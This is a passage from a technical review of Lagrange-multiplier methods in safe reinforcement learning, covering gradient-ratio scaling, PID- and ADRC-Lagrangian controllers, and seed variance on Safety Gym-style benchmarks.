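$$\beta_k=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert},$$

and update the policy in the direction

$$(1-u_k)\,\nabla J_R-u_k\beta_k\,\nabla J_C,\qquad u_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{1+\lambda_k}.$$

At λ = 1, reward and cost then influence the policy equally, regardless of their units. If all rewards are 10 times larger, β is also 10 times larger, and the required λ stays the same.

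The test used PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. λ started at zero, with an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1. Without the scaling, the three runs differed widely. λ settled at values roughly a factor of ten apart, except that with the largest rewards it hadn't reached its final value when training ended. With the scaling, the learning curves were nearly identical. Runs without a proportional term, on PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal2, gave similar results. These runs also confirmed the argument about units. Without the scaling, a learning rate of 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10 produced the same dynamics as 0.01 with the original rewards and 0.001 with rewards multiplied by 0.1.

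Gradient-ratio scaling makes the policy update independent of the units of cost, but a plain update for λ still depends on them. If a benchmark counted every unsafe step as 10 instead of 1 and raised the limit from 25 to 250, λ would move 10 times as fast towards the same target. Adam's steps hardly depend on the units of cost, but without gradient-ratio scaling the target for λ still depends on the units of reward. Using Adam with gradient-ratio scaling, as Spoor and colleagues did, should remove both dependencies.

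CRAX shows how hard it is to infer the scale from a list of settings. Tomilin and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.1 before training, which on its own would make the required λ ten times smaller and a given learning rate effectively ten times faster. They also normalise advantages, which cancels this effect if their code normalises the reward and cost advantages separately, but not if it normalises only the combined advantage.

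### The best λ differs between tasks

If changes of unit were the only obstacle, gradient-ratio scaling would give every task the same best λ, close to 1. Spoor and colleagues used this scaling in all their PPO runs, so their results can test this prediction. They trained policies with λ fixed at each of 25 logarithmically spaced values from 0.1 to 10. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ten seeds, for a total of 2,000 runs of 35 million steps each.

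For each task, they smoothed the curve of cost against λ and took the λ at which it crossed the cost limit as the best fixed value. They then trained new policies at that value and compared them with PPO-Lagrangian, which started from λ = 1. The table gives the results for a limit of 25, with standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Task | Best fixed λ | Cost with λ fixed | Cost with gradient update |
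|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 |
| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 2.3 |
| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 28.1 ± 5.9 | 25.4 ± 2.4 |
| HopperVelocity | 1.11 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 24.5 ± 6.2 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 1.19 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 5.6 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1.70 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 |
| AntVelocity | 1.28 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 27.8 ± 5.0 |

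The best value still varied sixfold, from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 also raised the best λ, from 2.31 to 4.67 on PointGoal1 and from 0.73 to 2.24 on PointPush1. Equalising the two gradients therefore brings λ into a convenient range, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent must give up on a particular task.

The results in the third column are a reason not to treat these values as known optima. In six of the eight tasks, the supposedly best fixed λ produced an average cost of 14.1 or less, far below the limit it was chosen to meet. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to the smoothing of the curves. The gradient update brought average cost to within about 5 of the limit on every task. It gets closer to the limit because it adjusts λ in response to the current policy's cost, while a fixed λ depends on new runs behaving like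 the average of earlier ones.

Some tasks may have no fixed λ that works. In the shortcut-and-detour example, a small change in λ switched the best policy from one extreme to the other. HalfCheetahVelocity looks similar at the looser limit of 400. With λ fixed at 0.79, the average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Since cost can't be negative, this suggests that a few runs had very high costs while most were close to zero. Three runs at about 900 and seven near zero would give roughly these figures.

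### The initial value

λ commonly starts at 0 (Stooke et al., Tomilin et al., Zhang et al.), 0.001 (SafePO's documentation) or 1 (Spoor et al.). How much the choice matters depends on how far the initial value is from the λ the task requires and how quickly λ can reach it.

A low initial multiplier delays safety. With plain gradient updates, a multiplier that starts at zero reaches λ* only after a cumulative violation of at least λ*/η. Each unit added to the initial value, up to λ*, lowers this minimum by 1/η. On CRAX's Point Goal task, where a learning rate of 3 is equivalent to 0.003 on episodic cost, 1/η is about 333, the violation accumulated over about 13 updates with cost at twice the limit.

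A high initial λ can stall learning of the task. It gives the reward gradient little weight, and an agent that has not yet learned to reach goals can avoid nearly all cost by staying where it is. λ then falls slowly, because cost can't go below zero. With a limit of 25, the excess is never less than −25, but it has no comparable upper bound. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 228 on CRAX's level 1 Push task, an excess of 203, so λ could rise there about eight times as fast as it could fall. At a learning rate of 3, an initial λ that is too high by 5 would need at least 134 updates to come down.

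There is little direct evidence on how much the initial multiplier matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that performance may depend heavily on it, but their sweeps vary only the learning rate. The closest test, in CRAX, uses a related method, P3O, whose penalty coefficient rises by 10% after a violation and otherwise falls by 10%. Tomilin and colleagues started the coefficient at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with three seeds each. On Point Push, a higher starting penalty went with a lower return (57.1, 47.9 and 34.0) at nearly the same cost, as we would expect if early caution slows learning. But return barely changed on Point Goal, and on Reacher Reach it was 66.5, 31.4 and 76.5, with no consistent trend.

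Stooke and colleagues suggest starting at λ = 1 with gradient-ratio scaling, since reward and cost then begin with equal influence, though they kept zero as the initial value in their own tests. Judging by the fixed-λ sweep, 1 is slightly too high for PointCircle1 and PointPush1 at a limit of 25 and too low for the other six tasks. The gap is largest on PointButton1, where Adam at a learning rate of 0.035 needs about 96 updates to raise λ from 1 to 4.33 and about 124 from near zero. The difference of about 28 updates is less than 2% of a run of 35 million steps with 20,000 steps per update. In a run of 10 million steps with batches of 30,000, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, raising λ to 4.33 from near zero would take more than a third of training.

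## PID control of the multiplier and later tests of it

Under the gradient update, one learning rate determines both how quickly λ reacts to a violation and how much cost and λ swing afterwards. PID-Lagrangian uses separate terms to control these two effects. Stooke and colleagues took the idea from control engineering, where PID controllers commonly hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value. In PID-Lagrangian, the controller sets λ to hold the episodic cost at the cost limit d.

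### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm has three non-negative settings, the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. It remembers two numbers between iterations, a running sum I and the previous cost, and both start at zero. After each batch it takes the measured mean episodic cost J_k and computes

$$\Delta_k=J_k-d,\qquad \partial_k=\max(0,\;J_k-J_{k-1}),$$

$$I_k=\max(0,\;I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\max(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k).$$

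Δ is the current excess over the limit, ∂ is the latest rise in cost, and I is the sum of past excesses. If K_P and K_D are zero, only K_I·I remains, which is the gradient update with learning rate K_I.

Suppose the limit is 25, the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the running sum is 100 and the last batch had a cost of 30. If the next batch has a cost of 40, the excess is 15, the rise is 10 and the sum becomes 115, so λ = 1.5 + 1.15 + 1 = 3.65. If cost then drops to 20, the excess is −5, the rise counts as zero and the sum becomes 110, so λ = −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. PID control thus lowers λ sharply as soon as cost falls below the limit, whereas the gradient update, which uses K_I alone, would have lowered it only from 1.15 to 1.10.

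The proportional term K_PΔ provides most of this speed. It raises λ in proportion to the current violation and lowers it as soon as cost drops below the limit, however large the past violations were.

The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the limit. If keeping cost at the limit requires λ = 5, only the integral term's running sum can supply that value. With a proportional term alone, cost would have to stay permanently above the limit to keep λ positive.

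The derivative term reacts to rising cost even while cost is below the limit, so it can slow the rise before a violation occurs. Stooke and colleagues clip it at zero so that it resists increases in cost without impeding decreases. In the example, an unclipped derivative would have subtracted 2 from λ when cost dropped from 40 to 20, taking λ to zero. It would also subtract 2 if cost fell from 100 to 80, reducing the penalty while the policy was still far from safe.

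These quick reactions also make λ sensitive to noise. If the batch average is typically off by 5 or 6, noise alone moves λ by about 0.5 at a proportional gain of 0.1. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both new terms. Their proportional term uses a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each iteration, so it mostly reflects the last 20 iterations, or about 270,000 environment steps. The derivative term uses a 90% average and compares costs 15 iterations apart. The full method therefore has three gains and three smoothing settings, while the plain gradient update has one learning rate.

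### How the proportional term damps the oscillation

In continuous time, adding a proportional term with gain β changes the multiplier's rule from λ̇ = αg to λ̇ = αg + βġ, where g is the cost minus the limit. The same substitution as before then gives

$$\ddot{x}+\big(A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\dot{x}+\alpha g\,\nabla g=0.$$

The spring term αg∇g is unchanged, but the damping matrix has a new part. The oscillator's energy now changes at the rate

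$$\dot{E}=-\dot{x}^{\top}A\,\dot{x}-\beta\,\dot{g}^{2}.$$

Because ġ² is never negative, the new term can only remove energy, and does so whenever the cost is changing. This helps most where A provides little or no damping, as in the linear problems on which the gradient update never converges.

Platt and Barr obtained similar damping by adding a quadratic penalty on violations to the objective. Stooke and colleagues point out that this penalty also adds a term containing the constraint's curvature, which can be negative and so weaken the damping. The proportional term avoids this and leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

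In the worked example with α = 0.25 and curvature a = 0.2, adding a proportional gain β changes the damping ratio to (a + β)/(2√α), so a gain of 0.5 raises it from 0.2 to 0.7. The table compares the two rules when training starts at a cost of 50 and the running sum starts at zero.

| | Gradient update | With proportional gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| λ at the start | 0 | 12.5 |
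| λ when cost first reaches 25 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| Lowest cost | 11.8 | 22.2 |
| Size of each swing relative to the last | 53% | 5% |
| Total violation over training | 94 | 33 |

With the proportional term, λ starts high and has already fallen by a third when cost returns to the limit, instead of peaking there, so cost undershoots the limit by 2.8 rather than 13.2. If λ started from zero and only its later changes followed the new rule, the undershoot would fall to about 1.2, but the total violation would be 75 because λ would take longer to build up.

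The proportional term does not solve every problem from the previous section. If the unconstrained optimum keeps rising at a rate v because the agent is getting better at the task, the lasting excess cost is still av/α, which doesn't depend on β and equals 8 for v = 10. The term also barely reduces the effect of slow swings in reward learning. A swing of ±10 in the optimum over 63 time units moves cost by about ±0.8 with or without it. The term helps when the optimum swings at the oscillator's natural period, here about 12.6 time units. A swing of ±10 then moves cost by ±10 under the gradient update and by ±2.9 with the proportional term.

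Reducing the lasting excess still requires a higher integral gain, α. The proportional term makes raising it safer by restoring some of the damping that a higher α removes. At α = 1, for example, the damping ratio is 0.1 without the proportional term and 0.35 with β = 0.5. But if β stays fixed, the ratio keeps falling as α rises, reaching 0.175 at α = 4.

In this example, an unclipped derivative term with gain γ would multiply the ẍ term by 1 + γ, which is like putting a heavier weight on the spring. The cost would rise and fall more slowly, and with γ = 1 and no proportional term, the damping ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.14. Stooke and colleagues derive the general result and warn that the derivative method may be prone to instability. Clipping limits the extra inertia to periods when the cost is rising, when a slower response is useful.

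### The 2020 experiments

On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues trained agents with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. K_I was 0.01 throughout, and K_P was either 0 or 1. Cost and return both oscillated without the proportional term, but adding it eliminated the oscillation at good levels of return. The plots show individual runs, so averaging over seeds can't have hidden any oscillation, but they can't show how reliably the improvement occurs.

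The comparison on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, is more systematic. It covers a wide range of K_I at proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, with four runs per setting. With either non-zero gain, most oscillation shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. Stooke and colleagues then plotted final return against cumulative violation, which they define as

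$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

where π_k is the policy at iteration k. The proportional term produced combinations of high return and low violation that the gradient update did not reach at any learning rate they tried. This is a fair way to treat the baseline, because its learning rate varied over the same range as the new method's K_I.

The other three environments in the sweep showed the same benefit for K_I below 0.1, so a poor choice of K_I within that range does less harm. The falling damping ratios in the worked example may explain why the benefit disappeared at higher values.

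In a further run on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.001, the proportional term removed most of the cost oscillation without the sharp swings in λ that came with a learning rate of 0.1. The agent could therefore learn from reward in every iteration, which indicates why return can stay high.

Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term less thoroughly. On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, it removed the overshoot that remained under both the gradient update and the proportional-integral rule, and cost approached the limit more slowly. They also raised the limit after 5 million training steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, cost rose to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. The slower rise could give people monitoring a system time to intervene.

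Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand and present this as evidence that tuning is easy, but they don't report how many settings they tried. They also claim a new state of the art based on a comparison with the results of Ray and colleagues. Stooke and colleagues' agent has an LSTM, a network layer with memory, so part of the difference may be unrelated to λ. The comparisons with K_P = 0 in their own code avoid this problem and are the stronger evidence for PID control.

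### Later tests of the final policy

In theory, PID control shouldn't change what the agent eventually learns. When training settles with cost at the limit, Δ and ∂ are zero and λ is K_I·I, the same constant penalty that the gradient update would have reached. Stooke and colleagues make the equivalent observation that the oscillator's resting points do not depend on the new terms. A PID-trained policy could still be better if the gradient update hasn't settled by the end of training, or if large swings lead it to a worse local optimum. Later comparisons provide mixed evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter.

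In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that adds the agent's remaining cost allowance to the state, and used PID-Lagrangian as one of the baselines. They compared PID-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian on Reacher, a robot-arm task, and on simplified versions of two Safety Gym tasks, Point Goal and Car Goal. In the simplified tasks, the unsafe region has a fixed position near the goal and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. They used five seeds and gains of K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01. Even after "significant tuning efforts", they saw no significant difference in performance between the two methods, though PID control made training somewhat more stable.

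The table gives their results on two of the tasks, measured on data from training. The last two columns describe the worst episodes, and 1% of episodes had a higher cost than the figure in the last column.

| Task and method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.15 ± 0.44 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Reacher, PID-Lagrangian | −61.17 ± 0.13 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
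| Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 ± 0.45 | 19.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Point Goal, PID-Lagrangian | 2.90 ± 0.60 | 18.2 | 52.0 | 59.8 |

The Point Goal result is weak evidence against PID control, because the limit there was 20 and TRPO with no constraint had a mean cost of 16.2. Sootla and colleagues deliberately set the limit near the unconstrained cost, since their own method aims to keep every episode below it. But both multiplier rules control the average cost, which was already below the limit without a constraint. λ should therefore be close to zero under either rule, and both methods should behave much like plain TRPO, which also had a 90% quantile of 52.

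On Reacher, the cost limit was 10 and unconstrained TRPO had a mean cost of 18.2, so the constraint did bind. PID-Lagrangian matched the task score of TRPO-Lagrangian and had lower costs in its worst episodes, even though Sootla and colleagues had searched over learning rates and other settings for TRPO-Lagrangian on this task. They also report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher, so this result is at most weak evidence for PID control.

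### A test with very small gains

Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with ten seeds on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at two cost limits each. The gradient update used Adam with a learning rate of 0.035, and the PID rule used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. Each reported result is an average over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Limit | Return, gradient | Return, PID | Cost, gradient | Cost, PID |
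|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 4.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 6.6 | 22.3 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 15.6 ± 4.3 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 10.7 ± 2.3 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 41.8 | 46.1 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22.8 | 24.7 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
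| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 20.4 ± 3.3 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 | 1,683 | 1,444 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 25 | 3,128 | 3,132 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 25 | 2,746 | 2,965 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| AntVelocity | 25 | 3,387 | 3,332 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| HopperVelocity | 400 | 1,683 | 1,713 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 400 | 3,400 | 4,089 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
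| HalfCheetahVelocity | 400 | 2,940 | 3,366 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
| AntVelocity | 400 | 2,727 | 2,204 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither the PID rule nor the gradient update is consistently better and that the ranking depends on the cost limit. The PID rule had the higher return in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but its mean cost was within the limit in only 9, compared with 12 for the gradient update. The gradient update never exceeded a limit by more than 11%, while the PID rule had nearly three times the allowed cost on PointGoal1 at a limit of 10. Its higher return there is mostly due to its failure to enforce the constraint.

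The gains explain much of this pattern. When cost exceeds the limit by 25, the integral term raises λ by 0.0025 per update, while Adam raises it by about 0.035. The PID rule is faster only when the excess is above 350, which can happen early on the velocity tasks but not on PointGoal1. In the fixed-λ sweep, keeping PointGoal1 at a cost of 10 required a λ of about 4.7. The integral term would raise λ from its starting value of 1 to that level only if the excess averaged 21 over all 1,750 updates of the run, so λ was probably still rising when training ended.

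The proportional term had little effect, adding less than 0.002 to λ at the final excess of 17.5 on PointGoal1. These runs therefore compare an ordinary gradient update with a slow one and provide almost no information about the damping that motivated PID control. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single configuration and that a broader search would be more informative.

The ratio K_P/K_I doesn't depend on the units of reward or cost, so we can use it to compare controllers across studies. It is the number of updates a steady excess must last before the integral term contributes as much to λ as the proportional term. The ratio was 100 for the DoggoButton1 runs at four limits, 10 for Sootla and colleagues, and 1 for Spoor and colleagues. In the CRAX benchmark, it is 1,000. "PID-Lagrangian" in a results table can therefore refer to anything from an almost purely integral rule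 to an almost purely proportional one.

### CRAX and violation during training

The CRAX evaluation by Tomilin and colleagues is the largest of these studies to measure both the final policy and the path of training. For the path, they average the excess cost over the whole run and divide it by the limit:

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt.$$

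C(t) is the episodic cost after t environment steps. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the limit, counting periods with no excess as zero. Over ten seeds, PID-Lagrangian had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight level 1 tasks. On the other two, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, neither method ever exceeded the limit.

This result agrees with the 2020 sweeps, although the simulator, code and gains differ. It is the best independent evidence that PID control improves the course of training. Final costs can be misleading, however. On Humanoid Velocity, both methods ended well below the limit of 25, at 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 14.3 for PID-Lagrangian, but both had exceeded it during training.

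PID-Lagrangian did not learn the tasks faster than PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues also measured the area under each reward curve, scaled by the best final return of any constrained method on that task. The average was 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian scored higher on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, while PID-Lagrangian scored higher on Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity.

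The final policies were about equally good overall. Across the eight tasks and three difficulty levels, PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return in 12 cases and PID-Lagrangian in 11, with one tie. PPO-Lagrangian led on six of the eight tasks at level 1, while PID-Lagrangian led on five at level 3. PID-Lagrangian's largest relative advantage was on level 3 of Reacher Reach, where it had a return of 42.7 and PPO-Lagrangian had 18.5. On level 2 of the same task, PID-Lagrangian had a return of 129.9 and PPO-Lagrangian had 66.6, but PID-Lagrangian's cost of 26.1 was slightly over the limit.

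Some of these differences can't be due to the multiplier. On level 1 of Walker Pathway, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 8,974 and PID-Lagrangian had 4,633. If cost never exceeds the limit, λ should stay at or very near zero under both rules, so the two algorithms should train on the same objective. The gap must come mostly from seeds or from differences in code. Since two nearly identical algorithms differed this much even with ten seeds, smaller gaps elsewhere in the same results are weak evidence of a real difference between algorithms.

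### The gain sweep in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues used base gains of K_P = 10, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, and varied K_P and K_I one at a time on three level 1 tasks with three seeds. Each cell shows return, then cost, and the cost limit is 25.

| Gains | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base values | 34.6, 25.1 | 20.8, 25.2 | 67.9, 24.2 |
| K_P = 1 | 34.8, 28.3 | 37.4, 23.5 | 81.2, 25.4 |
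| K_P = 30 | 34.2, 25.1 | 30.1, 25.9 | 40.5, 23.2 |
| K_I = 0.001 | 34.3, 25.0 | 38.2, 24.6 | 62.4, 24.2 |
| K_I = 0.1 | 34.2, 24.4 | 36.3, 25.0 | 62.5, 24.4 |

Final cost was again insensitive to the settings, except at K_P = 1 on Point Goal, where it settled at 28.3. A weak integral term would explain this, because cost then has to stay above the limit for the proportional term to keep λ high enough.

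The listed settings suggest that the integral term was indeed weak. Because the rule works on cost per step, an excess of 25 on Point Goal at the base gains immediately adds 0.25 to λ through the proportional term, but only 0.00025 per update through the integral term. Tomilin and colleagues also cap the integral at 1.0. If the cap applies to the running sum before multiplication by K_I, the integral term contributes at most 0.01. In that case, changing K_I by a factor of 100 would make little difference, which matches the sweep's results.

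On Reacher Reach, return fell from 81.2 to 67.9 and then to 40.5 as K_P rose from 1 to 30. Return fell similarly with the gradient update at high learning rates, as described in the previous section, and the cause may be the same. A strong proportional term passes noise in the cost estimate directly to λ, which interrupts reward learning. The effect should be largest on this task because its short episodes make a given excess in episodic cost five times as large per step as on Point Goal.

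The Point Push results are harder to interpret. The base gains gave a return of 20.8, while the four alternatives gave returns between 30.1 and 38.2. With ten seeds, the base gains gave 17.2, so the low figure was not just the result of three unlucky seeds. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 26.6 in the same ten-seed comparison. If Tomilin and colleagues had used the best gains from their sweep, PID-Lagrangian might well have outperformed PPO-Lagrangian on this task. Three seeds per setting are too few to be sure, but the ranking of the two methods on Point Push depends on how carefully the gains are tuned.

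Together, the four studies support PID control for reducing violations during training, if the proportional gain is large enough to have an effect. They don't establish that it produces better final policies. That would require a comparison in which both rules receive the same tuning effort, the constraint binds, and there are enough seeds to separate the methods. None of the studies meets all these conditions. Stooke and colleagues came closest to equal tuning but used four runs per setting, while the two studies with ten seeds used one set of PID gains for their main comparisons.

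### ADRC-Lagrangian

PID control requires the researcher to choose several gains, and values that work well on one task may work poorly on another. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make training less sensitive to this choice. They are not the Zhang and colleagues who swept multiplier learning rates in 2022. Their method is based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that estimates everything unknown about a system as a single disturbance and then cancels it.

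The first change is to the target. A PID rule compares cost with the limit d from the start of training, so an untrained agent with a high cost triggers a large penalty immediately. ADRC-Lagrangian instead compares cost with a reference r(t) that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If cost starts at x₀ and isn't yet changing, the reference is

$$r(t)=d+(x_0-d)\,(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

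where c_r controls how quickly the target tightens. With a starting cost of 50, a limit of 25 and c_r = 0.5, the target is 43.4 after two time units and 26.0 after ten.

The second change is an observer, a small running calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as policy updates and noise. The rule adds this estimate to its response. Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer's formula into the rule and obtain

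$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int_0^t\! e\,d\tau-\ddot r,\qquad e=J_C-r,$$

where ω is the observer's gain and k_p and k_d are two further settings. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral terms, and they prove that PID-Lagrangian is a special case. The formula also makes clear how close the methods are. If the reference is simply the limit, r̈ is zero and the rule is exactly an unclipped PID controller with a particular choice of gains. The observer therefore provides a new way to choose the three gains, and the moving target is what goes beyond PID control.

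The moving target avoids an abrupt penalty early in training, which should reduce later overshoot. But it also allows costs above the real limit while the target is coming down, and those count towards cumulative violation. The abrupt penalty might be better for applications where early violations do real damage.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a minimum value for ω above which the system is stable and the estimation error stays bounded. They argue that this removes the trial and error of PID tuning. The minimum depends on k_p, k_d and bounds on how sharply the unknown part of the dynamics responds to cost and its rate of change. Nobody knows these bounds in advance for a neural network in training, so a researcher would have to estimate them or pick a large ω.

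Another theorem states that above this minimum, ADRC estimates the disturbance with less error than integral control does at every frequency. Under a further condition on ω, its estimate also lags less. Both results compare ADRC with integral control, which is the kind of control the gradient update performs. They do not show that ADRC beats a well-tuned PID rule, which already has proportional and derivative terms to reduce the lag.

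In experiments on OmniSafe's benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations, up to 89% smaller violations and up to 67% lower average cost, with competitive reward. These are maximum reductions, so we can't infer from them what to expect on a typical task. The first two figures describe behavior during training, where PID control also has its clearest advantage. Lower average cost is an improvement when cost is above the limit, but below the limit it can mean that the agent is giving up reward for safety that the constraint doesn't require.

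## How much results vary between seeds

The seed determines the initial network weights, the obstacle layouts and the sampled actions, so two runs that differ only in their seed diverge from the first step. One untrained robot may spin while another rolls forward, and the first batch of episodes may put many hazards in a robot's path or only a few. The sampled actions also affect what the agent tries early on, and PPO learns only from what its current policy does. An agent that reaches a goal by chance early on therefore collects more data about reaching goals, while one that doesn't may train for millions of steps without learning much.

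The multiplier can widen these differences. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and one run has an average cost of 60 over its first ten batches while another has 30. A plain gradient update with a learning rate of 0.01 raises λ from zero to 3.5 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. After the division by 1 + λ, reward has 22% of the weight in the first run and 67% in the second. The first agent may learn to stay still before it learns to reach a goal, and its λ then falls slowly because cost can't drop more than 25 below the limit.

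Adam weakens this effect at the start of training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained variants of PPO-Lagrangian on the MetaDrive driving simulator. Two of the runs exceeded the cost limit by 45 and 150 in the first epoch, but Adam raised λ from 0.001 to 0.036 in both.

Updating the multiplier also makes cost vary less between seeds, because it pushes every run towards the same cost. On Walker2dVelocity with a limit of 400, Spoor and colleagues found a standard deviation in cost of 319 across ten seeds with λ fixed at its supposed best value, and 59 with the gradient update. But runs with similar costs can still have very different returns. On PointPush1 with a limit of 25, the standard deviation under the gradient update was 9% of the mean for cost and 47% for return.

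### What a handful of seeds can show

For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

$$\bar x\;\pm\;t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution. It is close to 2 for large samples but much larger for small ones, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Seeds | t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
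| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 s |

With three seeds, a table entry of "mean ± standard deviation" looks more precise than it is, because the 95% confidence interval for the mean is two and a half times as wide as the printed ±. With 20 seeds, the interval is only half as wide as the ±.

Variation between seeds was a known problem in ordinary reinforcement learning before Safety Gym existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports that the two learning curves looked as if they came from different distributions. It adds that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds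 or fewer, and that some averaged only their best runs. The first Safety Gym results, published in 2019, used three seeds.

Colas and colleagues showed that a formal test can still find a difference between two sets of runs of the same algorithm. They compared two sets of five DDPG runs, all from the same code, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and got a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two algorithms are equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

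A test at the 0.05 level should wrongly find a difference between two groups of runs from the same algorithm 5% of the time. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different standard deviations, was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. They suggest this may be because the results seemed to have two peaks instead of following a normal distribution.

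### The CRAX seed study

CRAX contains the largest seed study on a safe reinforcement learning benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms and unconstrained PPO on all eight level 1 tasks, with 20 seeds each and 500 million steps per run. They computed the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over the eight algorithms and both reward and cost.

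Averaged over tasks, the half-width was about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. With three seeds, the confidence bands of the learning curves overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear.

Most of this narrowing comes from the formula, whose factor shrinks as seeds are added. Dividing the half-widths by the factors in the table above gives a standard deviation of about 16% of the mean at three seeds and 18% at five, so the five runs agreed no more closely than the three. If the standard deviation stays at 18%, the half-width should be about 13% of the mean at ten seeds and 8% at twenty.

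Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That is reasonable for describing one algorithm, but comparing two is harder because both means are uncertain. If the standard deviation is 18% of the mean, two methods tested with three seeds each must differ by about 41% of the mean for the difference to be significant. The threshold falls to 26% with five seeds, 17% with ten and 12% with twenty, and many published improvements are smaller than that.

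Variation between seeds also differs greatly by task, which the averages don't show. At ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle (a standard deviation of about 7%), but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway (a standard deviation of about 42%). A researcher would need about four seeds per method on the first two tasks, and about 70 on the other three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two methods.

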